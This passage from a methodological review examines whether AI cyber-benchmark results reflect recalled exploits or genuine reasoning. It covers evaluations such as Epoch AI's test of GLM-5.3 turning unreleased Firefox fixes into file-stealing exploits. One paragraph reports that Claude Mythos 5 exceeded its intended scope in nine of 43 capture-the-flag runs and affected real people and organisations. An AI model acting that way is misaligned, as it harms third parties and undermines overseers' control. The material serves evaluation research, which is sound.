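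The 2025 study reportedly gave a separate result for contracts attacked after the models' cutoffs. For the 2026 version, Cheng and colleagues used 12 attacks, all of which came to light after the latest cutoff of any model they tested. The models had eight attempts at each contract. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took $35 million, about $15 million more than the next-best model. It was the only model to exploit one contract, makina, and only it and Claude Opus 4.7 exploited another, truebit.

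This is stronger evidence of exploit reasoning than the CyberGym and K-REPRO comparisons in one respect, because the models had to find the flaws without a description and build working exploits. If the stated cutoffs are accurate, the models can't have learned these exploits in training.

However, the set is small, so even with 12 successes out of 12, the 95% confidence interval for Mythos Preview's success rate runs from about 74% to 100%. That rate counts a success if any of eight attempts worked, so the rate for a single attempt could be much lower.

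The contracts may also resemble older ones, because developers often reuse smart-contract code. A model could then recognise a mistake it had read about in an attack on a similar contract. Whether that is recall or general expertise depends on how closely the two contracts match. Cheng and colleagues do not discuss web access, but they took the attacks from DefiHackLabs, a public dataset, so an agent that could search the web might have found a solution there.

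The dollar total is a poor measure for studying recall because one contract that holds a lot of money can outweigh many that hold little. Cheng and colleagues report that the total has doubled every 0.7 months for models since Claude Opus 4.5, but a model could move along that trend by exploiting one additional high-value contract. The number of contracts exploited would be more informative.

Adding older contracts would not have helped much in measuring recall in Mythos Preview. It succeeded on every new contract, so recall could not have raised its success rate on equally difficult old ones. A weaker model would be more useful for that comparison because its success rate could be higher on the old contracts.

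### Epoch AI's test on unreleased Firefox fixes

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into exploits before the fixes reached users. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) explains that Mozilla adds these fixes to Firefox's public source code, described as ordinary improvements, before shipping them. For a short time, anyone can study a fix for a flaw that is still present in the current release.

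The model received a Firefox version, some simple tools and the information public on the day of that version's release. Epoch AI told it to look for fixes that had not yet shipped, then left it to choose the flaws and plan the attack. To succeed, it had to build a web page that could read a file on a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker without the visitor doing anything except opening the page.

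GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, from 156.0 to 158.0.1. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The model had up to 48 hours, and its fastest attempt took 12.

This design makes exploit recall very unlikely. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, before the first of these Firefox versions came out, and the flaws were still unfixed in the versions under attack. The model could not look up later write-ups because Epoch AI ran it offline and gave it only information that was public at the time. Ament and colleagues do not date each fix, so one might have entered Firefox's source code before the model's training data ended. Even then, the model would have remembered a patch with an uninformative label rather than an exploit.

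The test was also harder than a normal one-day setting, because GLM-5.3 had to work out which of Mozilla's changes fixed security flaws and had no description of a flaw to prompt recall. When Xiao and colleagues tested Mythos Preview, they supplied the security patches.

Some of the attacks needed more than the fixes. In one attempt, the model used a memory bug to read and change the browser's memory, but it had to add several more stages because Firefox's other protections still kept it from the file. All the attacks on the most recent versions combined a flaw revealed by an unreleased fix with a separate, unpublished flaw. Epoch AI reported the unpublished flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October.

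The six successes are not independent, because some of the attacks relied on the same unpublished flaw and versions such as 157.0 and 157.0.1 differ only by a minor update. Six independent successes would give a 95% confidence interval of 54% to 100% for the success rate. If the six amount to only three independent tests, one for each main version, the interval would be 29% to 100%.

Ament and colleagues also don't report how many attempts the model needed for each version. The $1,000 cost of a successful attack excludes preparation. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and building the environment. It spent about the same on similar attacks against Google Chrome, but none worked. The researchers caution that better prompts or stronger open-weight models might succeed against Chrome.

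The test doesn't control for other kinds of memory. Firefox's code has been public for decades, and GLM-5.3 was probably trained on much of it, so the six successes don't show how well the model would do on software whose source code was not in its training data.

They also do not show how much recall contributed to GLM-5.3's CyberGym score. Epoch AI did not test the model on older Firefox flaws under the same conditions. A model that can work out new exploits may still use remembered ones when they are available.

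### Government institutes

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench and on CTF-Archive, a public set of 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges from a training platform at Arizona State University. CAISI reports one overall score for each benchmark. Its assessment also includes two software-engineering tests that provide a rough check for contamination. In the public test, SWE-Bench Verified, models fix reported problems in public code. In the private test, PortBench, they rewrite programs in another language.

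| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% | 75.3% | 41.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% | 87.1% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% | 81.0% | 78.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% | 89.6% | 80.1% |

Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability. CAISI disagreed, because the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own "uncontaminated" software-engineering benchmark, apparently PortBench. If GLM-5.2 had benefited more from memorised solutions than the American models, it should fall further behind them on this private test.

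The scores give mixed support to that idea. The gap between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 grows from 12 percentage points on the public test to 19 on the private one. But gaps tend to shrink when both scores are near 100%, so it is better to compare the odds of success. Opus 4.8's odds are 2.2 times GLM-5.2's on both tests. GPT-5.5's lead grows from a factor of 1.4 to 5.0. But the tests also involve different skills, so GPT-5.5 may just be especially good at rewriting programs.

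*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 in September and found it the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks. The assessment has no private exploitation test to compare with ExploitBench. Its private set of 30 malicious cyber requests measures whether models refuse to help, not whether they can build an exploit.

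Recall matters particularly when institutes estimate how many months one group of models lags behind another. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was similar in cyber capabilities to Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. Britain's AISI compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with closed models, which cannot be downloaded. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

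A newer model often has a later training cutoff than an older one, so it may have been trained on exploits published after the older model's cutoff. Suppose an old closed model and a new open one are equally good at analysis, but only the new one was trained on published solutions to some test items. The new model will score higher, and its developer will appear closer to the frontier than it is. Institutes could check for this by comparing the two models only on flaws disclosed after both cutoffs. The problem is much smaller if the test items and their solutions are private.

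CAISI's estimates of progress over time also use older scores from CVE-Bench and Cybench, a set of competition challenges. CAISI combines these with newer scores using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each model's ability from the tasks it solves and their difficulty. The method doesn't distinguish between tasks solved by reasoning and tasks solved from memory, so any recall in the older scores becomes part of the estimated trend.

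According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI normally gave agents internet access in its cyber tests in mid-2026 but no longer does. In one capture-the-flag test, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Agents in the earlier tests could have searched for solutions, so tests without internet access should give clearer evidence of what agents remember. For the same reason, scores from before and after the change are not directly comparable.

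### OpenAI and tests without a description

OpenAI reportedly tested GPT-5.3-Codex on CVE-Bench in the zero-day setting, without giving the model the applications' source code. This test would be part of an ablation only if OpenAI also ran the model on the same flaws with descriptions of the flaws included.

A high score in that setting would not rule out recall, because a running application often shows its name and version. Withholding the source code removes some cues for recall but also makes analysis harder.

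OpenAI (2026) has since classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for managing severe risks. Irregular, an outside evaluator, tested the model with its own suite, FrontierCyber. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 100% on short vulnerability research and exploitation tasks, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model could also consistently find and exploit serious flaws across a range of targets, but it did not break into fully hardened ones.

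A model is less likely to have seen the exact tasks in an evaluator's own suite, especially if the evaluator keeps them private. But if a private task uses a published CVE, the model may still know the exploit from elsewhere. Irregular's 100% result also cannot reveal a difference between old and new flaws on those tasks.

### Why evaluators use new or private tasks

Evaluators give reasons besides contamination for testing models on flaws that aren't publicly known. Anthropic had no public exploit benchmark that was hard enough when it first tested Mythos Preview, so it had the model search for unknown flaws in real software and build exploits for them. Like planting a new flaw, this excludes exploit recall. But the tester doesn't know how many flaws the model missed, which makes it hard to calculate a success rate or compare models.

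Cheng and colleagues regard such results as useful illustrations but would prefer precise scores from good public benchmarks. Public tasks let other researchers check a result, but Anthropic has published the SCONE-bench dataset and test program, so a model with a later training cutoff could learn the 12 attacks that were new to Mythos Preview.

CAISI wanted an uncontaminated benchmark to check a developer's claim. Epoch AI wanted to imitate an unsophisticated attacker who had only the information available at each Firefox release. This required unreleased fixes and a current browser, and adding a group of older flaws would have increased the cost without answering Epoch AI's question.

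## How can the comparisons be combined in one study?

Researchers can sort flaws by disclosure date and by whether an exploit was public, then run the same agents on every flaw under different conditions, for example with and without a description. This design tests whether agents do better on older flaws only where recall is possible. No study appears to have run the full design. Published figures allow one partial version of this comparison, for GPT-4.1 on CyberGym. The result tentatively suggests recall, but it is based on only 13 successes among the newer flaws.

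Suppose an agent exploits 50% of older flaws and 40% of newer ones, and half of the flaws in each group have a public exploit. If recall causes the drop, the agent might exploit 60% of the older flaws with a public exploit and 40% of all the others. If the newer flaws are just harder, the rates might be 50% and 40% whether or not an exploit is public. Comparing by date alone shows the same 10-point drop in both cases. Also sorting by whether a flaw has a public exploit shows a 20-point drop for flaws with one and no drop for the rest in the first case, and a 10-point drop for both groups in the second.

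A larger sample would not settle this. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) compares GPT-4.1's forecasts for periods before and after its cutoff. The paper warns that the confidence interval for the difference does not limit how large the effect of contamination could be.

### What each explanation predicts

Besides recall and difficulty, familiarity with the code is a third possible explanation for better results on older flaws. *CVE-Factory* (2026), which tests agents on repairing vulnerable code, attributes lower scores on newer CVEs to less familiarity with the code. Qwen3-Coder took an average of 6.4 steps to make its first successful edit on CVEs from before its release, and 10.3 on later ones. The table compares the predictions of all three explanations.

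| Test | Exploit recall | Newer flaws are harder | Older code is more familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort flaws by public exploit | The advantage of older flaws is concentrated where an exploit was public before the cutoff | The advantage is similar with and without an exploit | The advantage is similar with and without an exploit |
| Name the CVE in the instructions | The advantage grows | No change | No change |
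| Alter the target so that the published exploit fails | The advantage shrinks | No change | No change, unless the alteration disguises the code |
| Use a model with a later cutoff | The advantage extends to flaws disclosed between the two cutoffs | The drop stays at the same disclosure date | The advantage extends to flaws disclosed between the two cutoffs |

Changing the model separates recall from difficulty but not from familiarity with the code. Sorting flaws by whether they have a public exploit helps separate recall from familiarity, as long as both groups come from similar software.

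Newer flaws have had less time to attract exploits, which complicates the comparison in the first row. The new flaws that already have exploits may be unusually easy, which could hide a drop caused by recall. Researchers can reduce this problem by applying the same time limit to every flaw, such as counting only exploits published within 90 days of disclosure.

The third row is also less decisive than it looks, because memory can still affect scores after a task is altered. *LeakScale* (2026) split a benchmark into two balanced halves and trained two versions of a model, each on information about a different half. Training on this information changed the models' scores, and the effect persisted after both surface and structural changes to the tasks. A smaller advantage on altered targets would therefore support recall, but an unchanged advantage would not rule it out.

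ExploitGym could support much of this design. Wang and colleagues built it so that testers can withhold the description, the triggering input and the patch separately. The KernelCTF flaws come with complete exploits, so if recall matters, a description should help more on the older ones than on the newer ones. This difference should be smaller for the Syzbot flaws, which come only with programs that trigger them. Researchers would still have to date each exploit and search elsewhere for exploits of the Syzbot flaws.

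### Percentage points, ratios and odds

Crossing two comparisons tests whether one gap is larger than another, and the answer can depend on how the researcher measures the gaps. Huang, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs*, tested how well agents repaired 534 bugs in the Linux kernel. They recorded whether each patch stopped the crash and whether an AI judge also rated it equivalent to the developers' patch. A model that recalled the fix should gain more on the second measure, because many different patches can stop a crash.

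These are the results for Gemini 3 Pro, averaged over ten runs per bug:

| Outcome | Fixed before the cutoff | Fixed after the cutoff | Gap in points | Relative gap | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash stopped | 77.8% | 72.9% | 5.0 | 6.9% | 1.31 |
| Patch equivalent to the developers' | 16.7% | 13.6% | 3.1 | 22.7% | 1.27 |

Huang and colleagues emphasise the relative gap, which is much larger for equivalent patches and seems to point to recall. In percentage points, the gap is larger for stopping the crash. The odds ratios are almost the same, which would suggest no special advantage for copying. Odds ratios are a reasonable default here because one success rate is near 80% and the other near 15%. Researchers should choose a scale before they see the results.

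Chance could also explain the gaps. The published percentages imply 218 bugs fixed before the cutoff and 316 after it. With ten attempts per bug, Gemini produced at least one equivalent patch for 33.0% of the earlier bugs and 26.3% of the later ones. The 95% confidence interval for that gap is about −1 to +15 percentage points.

### Disclosure date and description in CyberGym

Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 on CyberGym with and without descriptions of the flaws. For both conditions, they report how many of the flaws it triggered dated from after its training cutoff. They don't report the number of older flaws, but we can calculate it by subtraction. Without descriptions, the model triggered 3.5% of all 1,507 flaws, which is 52 or 53. Five of these were from after the cutoff, so 47 or 48 were older.

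| | Disclosed before the cutoff (1,365 flaws) | Disclosed after the cutoff (142 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| With a description | 133 (9.7%) | 8 (5.6%) |
| Without a description | About 48 (3.5%) | 5 (3.5%) |
| Gain from the description | 6.2 points | 2.1 points |

The description raised success by about four points more on older flaws than on newer ones. The relative increase was also larger on older flaws, at 2.8-fold compared with 1.6-fold.

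This pattern fits recall prompted by the description. GPT-4.1 might have learned about an old flaw but fail to recall it while searching more than a thousand files. A description that names the vulnerable function could prompt that recall. For a newer flaw, the same sort of description would still supply information, but the model would have no memory of the flaw to recall.

A general increase in difficulty explains the results less well, since harder flaws should also have lowered the success rate without descriptions. But the newer descriptions may have been less useful. Human experts checked 150 of the commit messages that CyberGym's automatic filter had accepted and found that six did not say enough about the flaw's location. Wang and colleagues do not report whether those six were older or newer.

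There are also too few successes on newer flaws to establish the pattern. If the description had added 6.2 points for those flaws too, GPT-4.1 would have triggered about 14 of them with descriptions, but it triggered eight. Eight successes out of 142 are consistent with a true rate from about 2.5% to 11%, and the five successes without descriptions are consistent with a rate from about 1% to 8%. If the four success rates came from separate samples, the 95% confidence interval for the four-point difference in the description's effect would run from about −1 to +9.

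GPT-4.1 attempted the same flaws with and without a description, so pairing the results by flaw could make the estimate more precise. In the most favourable case for recall, GPT-4.1 would have triggered every flaw with a description that it had triggered without one. The description would then have added 85 older flaws and three newer ones, compared with about eight newer ones expected if the cutoff made no difference. Even then, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.06. Without pairing, detecting a difference of this size with 80% power would take about 700 newer flaws, five times as many as CyberGym has for this model.

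CyberGym's reworded descriptions may also have weakened the memory cue. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, tested rewording on LiveCodeBench, a set of dated programming problems. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had done worse on the problems published after their cutoffs. The researchers used OpenAI's o4-mini to rewrite 400 of the problems so that the same solutions still worked, and the clear drop disappeared. Their experiment crosses disclosure date with wording, and the result suggests that some of the original drop came from the models' memory of the older problems' text.

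Zhang and colleagues found much the same with questions about scientific papers. Models tended to do worse on papers published after their cutoffs when they had to fill in blanks in the abstracts, but not when they answered reasoning questions that o4-mini had written from the papers. The researchers also examined 40 papers that were in the training data of OLMo 2, an open model, and estimated which training documents had most influenced each answer. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in questions but only 17.5% of the AI-written ones. They therefore caution that a test may be contaminated even if scores don't drop after the cutoff.

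A crossed study of CyberGym should include the developers' original commit messages as a third condition. If recall depends on the wording, agents' advantage on older flaws should be largest with the original message, smaller with the paraphrase and smallest with no description.

K-REPRO could provide a similar crossing without new tests if Pu and colleagues reported the effect of removing the commit messages separately for older and newer flaws. GPT-5.1 Codex Max lost a net 17 successes without the messages. If the messages had worked mainly as memory cues, most of those losses should be among the 58 older flaws. But even if all 17 net losses were among the older flaws, a drop of 29 percentage points there and none among the newer ones, a study this small would detect the difference only about 80% of the time.

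### Comparing models with different cutoffs

A flaw disclosed between two models' training cutoffs is new only to the model with the earlier cutoff. Both models face the same flaw, so a difference between their results can't come from one having an easier target. It could come from recall or general ability, and researchers can estimate the ability gap by testing both models on flaws new to both.

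Suppose one model has a cutoff at the start of 2025 and another at the start of 2026. Both attempt the same flaws, with an equal number from each year:

| Year of disclosure | Model with the 2025 cutoff | Model with the 2026 cutoff | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 (old for both) | 40% | 52% | 12 points |
| 2025 (old only for the second model) | 30% | 50% | 20 points |
| 2026 (new for both) | 28% | 40% | 12 points |

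The second model leads by 12 points on the 2026 flaws, where neither model can recall an exploit, and by 20 points on the 2025 flaws. The 8-point difference is the estimated effect of recall. The usual before-and-after comparison would show an 11-point drop for either model, because it would include 3 points caused by the newer flaws being harder.

This estimate relies on the assumption that, without recall, the second model would also have led by 12 points on the 2025 flaws. The 2024 flaws provide a partial check. Both models could have learned those exploits, so a 12-point lead on the 2024 flaws supports the assumption if the models remember exploits about equally well.

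The assumption would fail if the second model were especially good at exploiting a kind of flaw that was common in 2025. It could also fail if the second model had trained on code written in 2025, which would help it even if it remembered no exploits. To separate that effect from recall, researchers could divide the 2025 flaws by whether an exploit was public before the second model's cutoff. If recall explains the extra 8 points, they should come mostly from the flaws whose exploits were public by then.

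A standard statistical model extends this method to any number of AI models:

log-odds of success = model's ability − flaw's difficulty + r × exposure

Exposure is 1 if an exploit was public before the model's cutoff and 0 otherwise, and r is the effect of recall. The equation gives each flaw its own difficulty, so the estimate of r depends mainly on flaws whose exploits appeared between two models' cutoffs. Adding models with different cutoffs helps, but it can't make up for a shortage of such flaws.

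This comparison needs a large number of flaws. If the 2026 flaws were used to measure the ability gap, the two models in the example disagreed on 30% of flaws, and there were 200 flaws from each year, the 95% confidence interval for the 8-point effect would run from about −2 to +18 points. Detecting the effect with 80% power would take about 670 flaws from each of 2025 and 2026.

The existing CyberGym test has 54 flaws disclosed between the cutoffs of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 88 disclosed after both. The published totals don't show how each model did on those 54, so comparing the models on them requires results for each flaw. Even with those results, a success rate of around 10% would give only five or six successes per model.

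Huang and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on their kernel bugs, and it stopped the crash for 67.9% of bugs fixed before its cutoff and 61.8% of those fixed later. This drop is slightly larger than Gemini 3 Pro's. But both models have a January 2025 cutoff, so either recall or a change in bug difficulty would produce the same pattern in both. Testing a model with a cutoff before June 2024 would help separate these explanations, because every bug in the set was fixed after that date. If that model showed a similar drop at January 2025, recall could not be the reason.

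No published security study appears to have used staggered cutoffs to measure recall. Zhang and colleagues tested science questions on models that would have suited a staggered comparison, two from each of four developers, with different cutoffs, but they compared each model only with itself, before and after its cutoff. Scores on the AI-written questions rose by an average of 2.2 points after the cutoff, and the researchers suggest that later papers may have produced easier questions. A staggered comparison could have tested that explanation.

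*What Improves During Pretraining?* (2026) comes closer to the full method, although it concerns general knowledge and reasoning tests. The researchers used models trained on text up to successive dates and accounted for differences between questions and between years. Models trained on text from after a benchmark's release did not assign higher probabilities to the right answers, which would be expected if they had learned them from that text. The researchers say their checks are evidence against leakage as the main explanation for their results, but can't rule it out entirely.

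The method works best when the models have similar abilities. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, tried grouping models by whether they came out before or after a benchmark. In a set of 12 models, nine of 11 benchmarks were older than every model, so those nine had no unexposed group. In a larger set of 69, the only unexposed models were a few old, weak ones. The estimated effect of exposure on one mathematics benchmark was positive or negative depending on how the researchers weighted the questions. They got a stable estimate only for a benchmark released midway through the range of the models' cutoffs, where exposed and unexposed models overlapped in ability. Exposure there raised the odds of a correct answer by about 28%.

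All the models should also run in the same agent program. When Jang and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 70 matched kernel tasks, it solved 31 in Claude Code and 20 in OpenCode. On Linux tasks with a PoC, it solved 19 in Claude Code and 10 in OpenCode, but on the Windows ones it solved 5 and 6. An agent program can therefore widen the gap between two models on some flaws and narrow it on others, which would violate the assumption of a constant ability gap. ExploitGym's main results have this problem because it ran most developers' models in those developers' own agent programs.

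### What a report should publish

Most of the crossings in this section require only a table with one row per attempt and a record of the dates and test conditions.

| What to publish | Detail needed | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | First public trace, patch and disclosure of each flaw; each model's stated cutoff and its source | Sorting the flaws by a different date, or for a new model |
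| Exploit availability | Dates of the first PoC and the first working exploit, recorded separately, with the places searched | Testing whether the advantage of older flaws depends on a public exploit |
| Results for each attempt | Model, agent program, flaw, information supplied, outcome and reason for failure | Pairing results for the same flaw and comparing models with different cutoffs |
| Repeated runs | Every run, including failures | Separating chance from differences between flaws |
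| Network access | Permitted sites, a log of requests, and any lookups found in the transcripts | Excluding runs in which an agent found the answer online |

A single success rate can hide a lot of variation between runs. Jang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 five more times on their 25 Linux tasks with a PoC. It solved 8 to 13 tasks in each run, and it solved 21 of the 25 in at least one run. The 95% confidence interval for the average success rate was 32% to 50% when they accounted only for variation between runs, and 29% to 53% when they resampled the tasks. The second interval is more relevant to a study of recall because its findings have to generalise beyond the particular flaws it used.

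Researchers should publish every run because the number of attempts can also change the result of a comparison. When Huang and colleagues raised the number of attempts from one to ten, the gap between bugs fixed before and after the cutoff fell from 6.3 to 3.3 points for patches that stopped the crash, but rose from 2.6 to 6.8 points for patches equivalent to the developers' own.

Reporting results for each flaw also lets other researchers check whether the groups were chosen fairly. Studies should group flaws by whether the agent could have recalled them, never by whether it succeeded. *CleanScore* (2026) shows the danger of grouping by success, using a model deliberately trained on leaked test questions. When the analysis included only the 25 questions that the model newly answered correctly, its score on fresh versions of them appeared to rise by 40 percentage points. Comparing all the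 leaked questions with all the others avoids this kind of selection.

Restricting an agent's internet access does not necessarily rule out lookups. Wang and colleagues allowed agents in ExploitGym to access the Ubuntu and Python package repositories, among other sites. These repositories can hold later versions of the target software that include the fix, so a list of permitted sites is most useful with a log of what each agent downloaded.

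Publishing complete transcripts would make the results easier to check, but it could add working exploits to the training data of later models. Researchers can avoid this by publishing the outcomes and dates and sharing the attack code only with those who need it to verify the results.
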